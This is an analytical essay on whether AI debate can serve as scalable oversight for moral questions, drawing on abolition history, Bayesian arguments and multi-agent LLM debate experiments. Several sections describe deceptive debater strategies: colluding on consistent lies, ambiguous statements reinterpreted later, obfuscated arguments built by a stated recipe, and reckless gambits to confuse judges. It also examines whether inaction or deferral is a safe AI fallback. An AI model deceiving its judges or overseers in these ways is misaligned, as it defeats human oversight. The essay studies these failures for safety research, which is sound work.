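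Smith thinks philosophers may well be independent enough, since they rarely adopt a view just because a colleague holds it. But we have no good reason to think they are right more often than not. People tend to favor evidence for what they already believe, and being intelligent doesn't prevent this. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing.

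Smith thinks this is good news because philosophers can stop worrying about consensus, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on partial agreement. If Smith is right, the large majorities among ethicists on capital punishment and first-trimester abortion are not evidence that those ethicists are correct. Agreement might count for more when people reach it against their own prior convictions or interests, as some people did on slavery.

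### How people came to reject slavery

Almost everyone now condemns slavery, but for most of history almost nobody campaigned against it. 80,000 Hours, summarizing an interview with the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, notes that people questioned slavery in many earlier civilizations and that enslaved people periodically attacked it. But no moral campaign against it lasted or succeeded until British abolitionists began theirs in the 1700s.

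The British campaign grew fast. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes many pamphlets, poems and sermons, along with petitions to Parliament from all over the country and a boycott of slave-grown sugar by people of different social backgrounds and religions. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the movement for a while, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people overseas revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

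The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that argument alone achieved little against slavery. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she points out that American slaveholders answered the abolitionists with volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, whose employers would cast them out in a recession. Many slaveholders sincerely believed this. Anderson has also argued that appeals to the Golden Rule settled nothing, because slaveholders disputed how it applied. The slaveholders had a fortune at stake, and they denied the premises of their opponents' arguments, as Chalmers describes.

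Anderson gives more credit to action. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs, and she interprets each act as a declaration that they did not accept the regime. She holds that moral principles are those everyone could agree to live by, so on her view mass refusal is direct evidence against a principle. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats emancipation as an experiment in living, in which freed people helped work out what freedom meant by contesting the terms of their work.

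Yet some of Anderson's best evidence can also be used as an argument. Slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south asking to be enslaved. Anyone could point this out to a slaveholder who claimed that slaves were better off. The people who escaped supplied the evidence, and abolitionists could use it to persuade people who had never seen a plantation.

John Newton's change of mind about the slave trade is just as hard to assign to one cause. Newton captained slave ships, and the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* reports that he had no scruples about it despite being deeply religious. He came to look back in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. He had known the facts first-hand for decades, so learning them can't have been what changed his mind. Abolitionists might have changed it by argument, by making the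 trade disreputable, or by both.

The political scientist Neta Crawford gives argument a larger role. In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), she traces ethical arguments through five centuries of colonial history, including the abolition of slavery, and argues that they helped end practices that powerful states had profited from. Brown's history offers her some support. If enslaved people had fought back in many civilizations without bringing about abolition, resistance alone can't explain why abolition succeeded when it did. Most of the British petitioners had little to gain from abolition, so somebody had to persuade them to support it.

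But moral objections to slavery were old too, so argument can't explain the timing either. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath, in which a group formed in the late 1780s to persuade the British authorities to end the slave trade. The British navy then helped spread the ban by force, spending decades suppressing the trade. In Haiti enslaved people won their freedom by revolution, and in the United States ending slavery took a civil war. Argument was probably necessary in Britain, but it doesn't seem to have been enough anywhere.

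Anderson's account also can't explain every kind of moral change. Animals and small children can't organize petitions, yet many countries have laws against cruelty to both, presumably because other people argued on their behalf. And white Southerners organized in large numbers to defend segregation, so mass insistence can't be evidence by itself. Anderson would ask who holds the power, since she expects the powerful to be biased toward rules that benefit them.

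The history of slavery fits the limits explanation in one respect. Slaveholders resisted good arguments because they were biased, and the arguments eventually won over people with less to lose. However, better debaters would not have removed the bias, because it was in the audience. Even if the debaters had been AIs with no stake in slavery, a judge in Charleston in 1850 might have owned a plantation. AI debaters can also quote the testimony of people who suffer under a practice, but they can't produce it. If those people have no chance to speak or resist, both debaters may lack the most important evidence.

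### Winning by admitting ignorance

The debate game can accommodate partial agreement by letting a debater win by showing that a question can't be resolved. Irving and colleagues explain this rule with a long board game. Suppose the question is who would win with perfect play, and the debate allows only 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long to tell, so she and Bob play it out, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the debate was long enough to answer the question. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the answer depends on moves beyond the debate's limit.

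Alice could make the same plea about the vacation by arguing that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge thinks can be compared with every advantage of Alaska Alice could raise.

The rules of the board game determine whether Bob has won, but in a moral debate he has to persuade the judge that one consideration outweighs another. Alice needs only one premise that the judge is willing to doubt. If the method explanation is right, she can nearly always find one on the central questions of ethics, and debaters would rightly learn to plead ignorance about all of them.

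Unfortunately, the plea might also succeed when the question has a good answer. Suppose Alice and Bob debate slavery in front of a London judge in 1770, before the abolitionists have organized. Alice argues that nobody can settle the question, because Aristotle defended slavery, both sides quote the Bible, and respectable people disagree about whether slaves are worse off than the poor at home. Bob says that slavery is plainly wrong, but the judge has heard sensible friends deny every premise Bob offers. Alice could easily win, even though her plea would now seem shameful.

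Irving and colleagues acknowledge that developers can only partly measure whether they have the balance right. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that the game was useless. They might not notice a debater answering confidently when it should have pleaded ignorance, if its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. Moral questions make even the first problem hard to diagnose. Debaters might constantly plead ignorance because the questions really can't be resolved, or because they have found a trick that works on hesitant judges.

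Judges could limit the trick by making the debater specify what is unresolved. Ethicists who can't agree on a normative theory still agree that governments should not imprison people for their religion, so a debater can't use the dispute over theory as a reason to call that question unresolved. Irving and colleagues also suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. This would let Alice say that the clinic is probably the better choice without claiming to have proved it. But developers can't check confidence in moral claims the way they can check a forecaster's 70 percent chance of rain, by counting how often it rains after such forecasts.

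### Whether doing nothing is safe

If the honest answer to a moral question is "I don't know", someone still has to decide what to do. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreement to survive full reflection, and they don't require an aligned system to resolve it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, they count a system as aligned if it recognizes its uncertainty and chooses actions that work out acceptably however that uncertainty is resolved. The system can also hand the question back to people. Irving and Askell accept that a driver whose brakes have failed must immediately swerve one way or the other, but they believe that for long-term safety, doing nothing is usually a safe fallback.

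Looking for an action both sides can accept is a good idea, and AI systems might be better at it than people. The woman in the rowing club case could give the club the money, as she promised, and then ask its members to pass it on to the clinic. A deontologist should be satisfied, and a consequentialist might be too, unless the members are likely to spend the money on a new boat. Splitting the money would be worse, since it would break the promise and still leave some patients without treatment.

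Inaction is a very bad option here, because if the woman leaves the money in the bank, she breaks her promise and saves nobody. Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about who should get the money, but they can agree that she should give it to somebody.

Delay can also be terrible when the harm is already happening. Sentience Institute's chronology dates gradual abolition to 1792, when the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade in stages. The trade remained legal until 1807, and in those fifteen years British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people across the Atlantic. Condorcet, who proved the theorem about majorities, also wanted to end slavery slowly. In the Prindle Institute interview, Anderson says Condorcet agreed that slavery violated people's rights but feared economic collapse and the ruin of slaveholders, so his plan would have kept most slaves in bondage for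 decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately. Anderson attributes the difference to bias, though Condorcet may have thought he was being cautious.

Treating inaction as safe also requires assuming that allowing harm is less serious than causing it. Many deontologists accept this, but consequentialists typically don't, and Singer, writing about famine, argues that not having caused the suffering doesn't justify standing by. Falling back on inaction therefore means taking a side in one of the disagreements the fallback was supposed to avoid.

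Irving and Askell could reply that they had a narrower kind of safety in mind. They acknowledge that inaction may not be the best choice and claim only that it is hopefully safe and leaves people where they would have been without powerful AI. When a decision might be catastrophic and there is time to gather more information, waiting is often wise. This defense is reasonable for new and irreversible steps, but it is much weaker once people depend on a system for urgent decisions. If a hospital uses an AI system to allocate donated organs and the system defers to a committee, the organs may spoil before the committee meets.

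When a system hands a question back to humans, the people who receive it may be content with things as they are. Anderson recalls that Southern defenders of segregation were "happy to set aside a table and have people talk forever". Developers could at least require the system to state who the delay will harm and when a decision will come too late to help them.

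## Whether the history of philosophy is a fair test of the debate game

Philosophers' long disagreement is only slightly more likely under the method explanation than under the limits explanation, so it is not strong evidence against moral debate between AI systems. Strong evidence would also require philosophers to have argued under much the same conditions as the AI debaters. The conditions differ in several ways, but they differ least in what anyone can check when the arguments run out, and this condition probably matters most for ethics.

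### How much the record can show

Suppose someone starts out thinking that exactly one of the two explanations is true and that each is equally likely. How far should two thousand years without convergence move them? The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. If argument cannot settle moral questions, lasting disagreement is almost certain, so give it a probability of 0.95. If the trouble is human limits, lasting disagreement is still likely, because everyone who has ever argued about ethics had those limits. Give it 0.80. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the method explanation is then:

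(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

So philosophers' lasting disagreement about morality moves this person from 0.50 to 0.54. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, not on how striking the disagreement is. Someone who thinks that people would probably have overcome their limits by now might replace 0.80 with 0.40, and would end up at 0.70. Someone who agrees with Parfit that secular ethics has barely begun would use a figure above 0.80, and would learn even less from the record.

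The success of science is better evidence for the method explanation. Chalmers credits that success to experiment, which has "the power to compel agreement on the answers to big questions" (quoted in Leiter Reports, 2017). Scientists also have short lives, biases and careers to protect, yet they have converged on many big questions. If such limits kept ethicists from agreeing, we might have expected them to keep scientists from agreeing too. If the convergence of science has a probability of 0.9 under the method explanation and 0.5 under the limits explanation, then multiplying the earlier odds on the method explanation, about 1.19 to 1, by 0.9/0.5 gives about 2.14 to 1, or a probability of 0.68.

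That is a moderate lean, and a defender of the limits explanation can dispute it. People have more at stake in moral questions than in chemistry, so bias may do more damage in ethics. If that raises the 0.5 to 0.8, the total falls back to 0.57. Also, mathematicians converge by argument alone, which suggests that the problem in ethics is a lack of shared starting points rather than a lack of laboratories.

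Another century of human philosophy would hardly help decide between the two explanations, because continued disagreement is likely under both. An observation is more useful if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose experimenters recruit judges with opposed moral views and test whether stronger AI debaters bring them to the same answers. Suppose also that the probability of such agreement is 0.1 under the method explanation and 0.6 under the limits explanation. Agreement would then lower the probability of the method explanation from 0.68 to 0.26, and a lack of agreement would raise it to 0.83. With these numbers, either result would change the estimate more than the whole record of disagreement did.

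### How the debate game differs from academic philosophy

| Feature | Academic philosophy | Debate game |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | Nobody has the authority to end a dispute | A judge picks a winner after a limited number of statements |
| Payoffs | Both sides can build careers on one dispute | One debater's gain is the other's loss |
| Answers | Philosophers revise their views as they go | Debaters commit to an answer and lose if they switch |
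| Scope | Many authors pursue many lines of argument | Each debate follows one line |
| Skill | Rival views attract defenders of unequal number and ability | Copies of one system argue both sides |
| Last step | Usually an intuition or a disputed premise | Ideally a fact that the judge can check |

The debate game's rewards should make lasting disagreement less likely, because a debater gains only by winning, whereas two philosophers can both benefit from a dispute that never ends. Debaters are also free to agree, so a system that expects the other side's answer to win can give the same answer from the start. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but saw that the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Rewarding only victory also has a drawback. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, since losing badly is no worse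 than losing narrowly. A debater who is losing a moral argument might similarly introduce a bizarre hypothetical case in the hope of confusing the judge. To discourage this, the judge could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of only naming a winner.

Fixing the answers in advance should also help, as it did in the experiment with handwritten digits. The effect was larger when the judge saw only four pixels. In that case, letting the liar change its answer during the debate cut the honest debater's win rate from 85.2 percent to 59.7 percent. Philosophers can change their answers too, and they refine a theory when an objection succeeds.

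In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a further rule that would be useful in ethics. They tested debate with human debaters and judges, and found that dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, they propose saving a copy of the debater at each statement and letting the opponent question the copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose a meaning to suit the dispute. If a debater says that pushing a man off a footbridge "uses" him, its copy would have to explain what counts as using someone without knowing which case the opponent has in mind. But these rules bind a debater for only one debate, and in the next it can defend a refined theory and deny a new premise.

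In philosophy, a view may look strong because unusually gifted people happened to defend it. The debate game removes this source of doubt because the same system argues both sides with equal skill. Irving and colleagues also suggest holding each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed, or giving one side bonus points, as Go does for the player who moves second. Reversing the order would at least expose order effects like those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in trolley cases. But equal skill does not by itself make the true answer more likely to win. If both sides of a moral question have equally good arguments, matched debaters will each win about half the time.

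Having a judge makes the debate game less different from philosophy than one might expect. Dai compares philosophy to a debate without end, whereas a judge ends the debate game. Irving and colleagues think courts are a useful comparison, because expert witnesses there explain technical matters to juries who know nothing about them. But when a jury's verdict ends a murder trial, no one thinks it has settled whether capital punishment is just.

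Following one line of argument works well when a single flaw rules out an answer, as a missing passport rules out a trip to Bali, but less well when the answer depends on weighing many considerations. For those cases, Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarize all the considerations and the other challenge any part of the summary, until they are arguing about just one. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Moral considerations often don't simply add up. For example, the pleasure people get from a joke usually counts in its favor, but not if they are enjoying someone's humiliation, and a debate that looks at the pleasure in isolation will miss that difference.

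The biggest difficulty is the last step. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw, since the judge has nothing to check. A dispute about the rowing club includes checkable facts, such as what treatment at the clinic costs. But in a thought experiment, the judge already knows everything the debaters know.

That could matter a great deal, because debate seems to help most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has improved accuracy in experiments with such a gap in information, but not so far in experiments with little or no gap. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two teams who used the same questions about short stories and reached opposite conclusions. The team that found a benefit thought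 one reason was that its judges could not read the story. In the footbridge case, by contrast, the judge is given all the facts.

### A debate that ends at an intuition

A small argument tree shows what can happen when the judge has no fact to check. Alice argues that it is right to push the man off the footbridge, and Bob argues that it is wrong. By stipulation, the push will save the five people and nobody will ever find out. Two judges, Carol and Dan, hear the debate separately. They agree about everything except one premise. Carol believes killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, and Dan believes it makes no difference.

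Alice opens by saying that five lives outweigh one. Bob has three possible replies:

| Bob's reply | Alice's best answer | Carol picks | Dan picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man might not stop the trolley | The case stipulates that he will | Alice | Alice |
| People would live in fear of being pushed | The case stipulates that nobody will find out | Alice | Alice |
| Pushing him uses him as a means | He would be just as dead if he died as a side effect | Bob | Alice |

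We can find the best play by working backward from the verdicts. Bob can win in front of Carol only with the reply about using the man, so he chooses it. Every reply loses in front of Dan, but Bob may as well choose the same one, since it is the only one that could win if Dan's views were in doubt. Alice could try a different answer, such as the looped track, where the turned trolley also has to hit someone in order to stop. Suppose Carol thinks it wrong to turn that trolley too, so the comparison doesn't change her mind. The two debates can then be identical word for word, without either debater making a mistake, and Carol will still rule for Bob while Dan rules for Alice.

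In the notation of the debate proposal, with x for Alice's opening, y for Bob's reply and z for Alice's answer, Alice wins before a judge H if:

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z) = 1

This is true if H is Dan and false if H is Carol. We can't use the theorem about debate to decide which of them to appoint, because it takes the right answers as given.

Better debaters could still help by finding a new branch of the tree, perhaps a case neither judge has considered that would change Carol's or Dan's mind. If the limits explanation is right, such branches exist and people have been too slow or too biased to find them. If the method explanation is right, each new branch will end at another premise on which some pair of judges disagrees.

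A panel of judges would give more consistent verdicts than a single judge, but it would not resolve the dispute. Among the philosophers who took a side on the footbridge case in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 72 percent would not push. If three of them were chosen at random as judges and voted according to their views, Bob would win about 81 percent of the time. He would win more reliably with a larger panel, but only because Carol's view is more common than Dan's.

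Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) treats human judgments as the leaves of the argument tree, the points where each branch ends. The whole procedure is safe only if it can withstand systematic errors in those judgments. With Carol and Dan, we don't know which judgment is the error.

### Strong judges and weak judges

In Irving and Askell's threshold model, debate helps judges above some level of ability and misleads those below it. Strong judges can follow an argument they could not have invented and check its consistency, while weak judges readily accept statements that reinforce a bias.

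Training amplifies small differences between judges. Suppose that with one judge, an honest argument beats the best misleading one 55 percent of the time. Honesty wins slightly more often, so the debaters will gradually learn to be honest in nearly every debate. If the figure is 45 percent with another judge, the same training will teach them to mislead in nearly every debate.

This is a simplification. Irving and Askell allow that there may be a wide middle region where debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. The threshold may also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many. For example, someone who is well above the threshold on a question about passports might be well below it on how much they owe to strangers.

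Making the debaters cleverer does not bring a judge above the threshold. Irving and Askell saw a small example when they had experts debate a question in theoretical computer science. The judge, a layperson, picked the lying expert because they had misunderstood the question. The honest expert knew the subject but did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. Letting the judge ask questions throughout a later debate solved the problem. A moral prejudice would be harder to uncover this way, since a prejudiced judge does not feel confused and has no reason to ask.

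People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues worry that Bob's best argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and that a single debate may be too short to defend it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

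Perhaps developers could find better judges. Irving and Askell hope for "superjudges", modeled on superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. But researchers identified superforecasters by comparing their predictions with what happened. Nobody can score moral judges that way, and choosing those who agree with ethicists would build in the ethicists' views. Developers could instead choose people who judge factual debates well and hope that the skill carries over to ethics. Irving and Askell did not know whether it would, and the UK's AI Security Institute still lists problems inspired by their paper among those it wants researchers to study.

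Dai is more worried about what debate might do to the judges. Commenting on UK AISI's post about debate, Dai argues that people readily accept mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, so their final views depend on the path they took. On this view, a judge who has heard a thousand clever moral arguments might end up further from the truth than before. A reply in the same discussion compares philosophical theories to Newton's physics, which is false but works well within known limits. Debaters might be unable to establish the right theory, but they could show that a question lies outside the range where people have tested their current one. Bob could say, for example, that our intuitions about killing come from ordinary life and are a poor guide to trolley problems.

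The judge's limits also weaken the experiment proposed earlier, in which stronger debaters try to get opposed judges to agree. Even if the limits explanation is right about why philosophers disagree, the judges may be too biased to respond to better arguments. Suppose this bias lowers the chance of agreement under the limits explanation from 0.6 to 0.2. A failure to agree would then raise the probability of the method explanation from 0.68 to only 0.71, instead of 0.83. Experimenters would therefore need to vary the judges as well as the debaters.

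### When the last statement still changes the verdict

Irving and colleagues consider a debate to have failed if late statements still swing the judge. This test is easiest to apply if the judge reports a confidence level after each statement. In the vacation debate, the judge's confidence in Bali might go from 80 percent to 20 when Alice mentions the passport, back to 85 when Bob mentions the express service, and then to 83 and 84 as the debaters run out of things to say. In a moral debate, it might go 75, 30, 70, 35, 70, which would be a failure because the verdict would depend on when the experimenters stopped the debate.

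Passing the test is less informative. A judge may stop changing their mind because they are tired or because these particular debaters have run out of ideas. Experimenters could check for this by letting the debate run past its usual limit or bringing in fresh debaters to attack the winning answer.

The test has a deeper gap, because debates can pass it without bringing the question any closer to an answer. Carol might settle at 10 percent confidence that pushing is right and Dan at 90 percent, and each debate would pass if neither moved again however long it went on. Philosophers would also do rather well on the test. Their views barely changed between the two PhilPapers surveys, but they remain divided.

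So experimenters need to measure both how much each judge's view is still changing and how far apart the judges' views end up. If the method explanation is right, moral debates may fail on either measure. Judges would keep changing their minds if they had no firm views, and would settle on different answers if they did.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

A debate can also go wrong with an excellent judge, if a debater wins with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano came across the problem when people debated physics questions, and they give a recipe for such arguments:

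1. Choose a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the smaller claim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Defend the smaller claim in the same way, and repeat.

After enough rounds, you are either defending something true or have collected so many false assumptions that you can support almost anything.

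*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice divides the smaller numbers that might be factors into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Under the original rules, he has to choose one to attack, and will probably choose a true one.

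The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because honest arguments can look the same. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments about physics, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favor the honest side. Even if each of a hundred independent steps is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only about 37 percent.

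Experts often have good reason to be confident in an answer even when they can't explain every step to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think this is a large part of the problem, and virtue ethicists say something very similar about practical wisdom. A wise person may see what the woman should do with her friend's savings because they have lived through many similar conflicts. If an AI system had such wisdom, it would still have to turn it into explicit steps for the judge, and a glib opponent could cast doubt on each one.

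Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is a new set of rules under which Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks a claim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that claim down further.
4. They repeat this, with higher stakes in each round.
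5. A human judges the final claim, which shows how far off Bob's last probability was.

Alice scores by correctly saying which way Bob's probabilities are wrong. In the arithmetic example, suppose one of the ten claims is false. Bob can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't pick out the claim for which 90 percent is badly wrong. She will probably pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only a tenth, and if she uses the same trick in the next round, Bob will be off by about a hundredth. She therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

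Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover does poorly on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. An honest prover can always earn a reward, provided her argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. This condition is necessary because the estimator can also attack a correct argument, by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its claims. The original proof defined stability incorrectly, and they corrected it in a version dated July 2026.

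### Whether moral arguments are stable

The definition uses a number, ρ (rho). If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If 40 of 60 studies are favorable, ten of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. So ρ is 4, and a 1 percent chance of error in each study creates at most a 4 percent chance of error in the conclusion. In a chain of premises that all have to be true, one error is enough to undermine the conclusion, so ρ equals the number of premises.

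Some moral arguments are stable by this measure. If 90 of 100 equally weighty considerations count against imprisoning people for their religion, 40 of the 90 would have to be mistaken to produce a tie, so ρ is only 2.25. But if 51 of 100 considerations favor giving the money to the clinic, a single mistake produces a tie, and ρ is 51. Arguments are therefore unstable on close calls, which are the moral questions people most want help with.

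Philosophers tend to reach surprising conclusions through chains of argument. If Parfit's route to the Triple Theory had twenty steps that all had to hold, ρ would be 20, and in the worst case a 5 percent chance of error at each step would guarantee that the argument failed. Parfit's conclusion might still be right, but an honest debater could not count on winning with his argument.

The footbridge debate is as stable as the definition allows, even though everything in it depends on one premise. With a single premise, ρ is 1, so a doubt about the premise passes to the conclusion without growing. Stability limits how errors spread from the parts of an argument to the whole, but it doesn't settle whether Carol or Dan is right about the premise. The proof assumes that each claim has a correct answer and that human judgment supplies the correct answers for the claims at the bottom of the argument.

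An honest prover who has only unstable arguments loses, and the system gives no answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe outcome, and it resembles the admissions of ignorance that the original game allows. Nobody knows how often it would happen, even outside ethics. Buhl and colleagues, who built their case for debate around this protocol, left the space for evidence of stability blank. They considered only AI research and excluded questions that involve value judgments.

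Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the problems people care about will divide neatly into two groups. Some, like mathematical proofs, depend on every step, and a computer can check them. Others, like most scientific claims, rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, and the new protocol can handle those. Much of moral philosophy falls between the two, because its arguments are as long as proofs but rest on uncertain premises. A computer could check that Singer's conclusion about famine relief follows from his premises, but hardly anyone has denied that it does.

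## What AI systems have done when they debate moral and contested questions

AI systems that debate moral questions often end up agreeing, but the published experiments give little reason to think that the better argument persuaded them. The outcome often depends on which system spoke first, what instructions the debaters had or which standards the judge applied. Most of the questions in these experiments are also unlike the ones that divide philosophers.

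### How often debaters agree

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three language models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate in pairs about posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used the 1,000 posts, out of 3,272, that most divided the forum's users. A model could blame the poster, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or it could ask for more information.

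Each model first gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If their verdicts differed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Unlike the debate game, these debates had no judge, and neither model gained anything by winning. The models had instructions to find the correct verdict, and to change their answers if necessary but not merely to reach agreement.

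| Pair | Percent agreed at once | Percent agreed later | Percent never agreed | Percent of debates in which each model changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

(The published figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

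Between about three fifths and three quarters of the debates that began in disagreement ended in agreement. Philosophers changed their views far less in the eleven years between the two PhilPapers surveys. But nearly all the agreement between GPT and Gemini came from Gemini changing its verdict, since GPT changed its own in only six of their 1,000 debates.

We can't tell whether Gemini was right to give way, because nobody knows the correct verdicts in these disputes. GPT was much more lenient in its first verdicts, clearing the person who wrote the post roughly four fifths of the time, while Gemini did so about half the time. Their debates may have corrected Gemini's harshness or spread GPT's leniency, and the rate of agreement would look the same either way.

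The models' stated reasons also became more alike. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The overlap between the two debaters' lists grew by 30 to 60 percent in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6 to 17 percent in debates that never reached agreement. This suggests that the models did more than copy each other's verdicts, although a model that adopts a verdict can easily adopt the reasons given for it too.

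When the models were instructed to prioritize convincing their opponents, they changed their verdicts less often and agreement fell significantly. Since the debate game also rewards winning, it would probably produce less agreement than these cooperative exchanges did. That need not be a fault if the arguments help the judge, but it means we can't use the figures in the table to predict how the game would turn out.

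Sachdeva and van Nuenen also paired two versions of the Llama 3.1 model with the three main models. The smaller version failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 percent of debates, and the larger, with almost nine times as many parameters, failed in 8 to 15 percent. The smaller version often changed its verdict, but frequently without reaching agreement. The limits explanation would predict that more capable debaters agree more often, as happened here, though this comparison covers only two sizes of one model. Debates between GPT and Gemini ended without agreement more often than the larger Llama's debates with any partner, so differences between models matter as well as size.

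The quarrels are mostly about ordinary expectations, such as whether someone should have acknowledged a friend's contribution before spending shared money. Two people can agree that failing to do so was rude without agreeing on a normative theory. At best, the experiment shows AI systems reaching the kind of agreement on practical cases that ethicists already have on many issues.

Debaters can also reach agreement by changing what they are trying to agree on. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three agents represented different parties to an ethical dilemma and chose from a fixed list of actions. After three rounds of plain debate, all three agreed in 6 percent of cases. The researchers then showed the agents a compromise. None rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change, so they never fully agreed. When the researchers combined the changes into one proposal and required a yes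 or no vote, all three accepted it in 78 of 82 debates.

The agents started with the question of whose view was right, but the 95 percent who accepted the proposal only had to decide whether they could live with it, which is an easier question. A proposal that everyone can live with may be all that the woman with her friend's savings needs, but it wouldn't settle whether a promise outweighs several lives. The experiment also used only five scenarios, so it can't show how often such compromises exist.

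### Giving way to the previous speaker

In another set of debates, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had the models speak in turn. Nearly 90 percent of debates ended in agreement after one round when Claude spoke first and GPT replied, but only about 40 percent did when GPT spoke first. The quarrels and the models were the same, so the difference came from the speaking order.

The 40 percent is also well below the 66 percent rate of immediate agreement when neither model could see the other's answer. Claude apparently disagreed with GPT more often after reading GPT's verdict than without reading it. The paper does not explain why.

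To separate stubbornness from conformity, Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave each possible verdict a score. The higher the score, the more likely the model was to choose that verdict:

score = M + D + α·s + β·p + γ·w

Here M is the model's general leaning towards the verdict, and D is how strongly the quarrel itself favors it. The term s is 1 if the model chose the verdict in the previous round and 0 if it did not. The term p counts how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds, and w counts how often it has already come up in the present one. The constants α, β and γ measure how much each of these matters. Translated into odds, the estimates were:

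| Model | Odds multiplied by, if the model chose the verdict last round | For each time it came up in earlier rounds | For each time it has come up this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

If GPT would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of blaming the person who wrote the post, that chance rises to about 90 percent when another model has just blamed that person. GPT hardly ever changed its verdict once it had given one, but it was the model most influenced by other models' verdicts before giving its own. Claude was almost unaffected by a verdict given earlier in the round. DeepSeek-V3.2, tested separately, was less likely to choose a verdict that its opponent had just given, with the odds falling by about half.

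The order of the speakers strongly influenced GPT and Gemini. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a similar effect in philosophers, whose moral judgments shift with the order of the cases. The AI results weaken one hope behind the limits explanation, that AI debaters might escape such influences.

A change of verdict is also hard to interpret. *Do language models have consistent moral views* describes an informal test in which a version of Llama completely reversed its position on one moral case after an argument that appealed to dignity. The reversal could be a good reasoner's response to a good argument, but as the post acknowledges, it could also be a reaction to confident language. One test would be to give the model an equally confident but nonsensical argument and see whether it changes its answer as readily.

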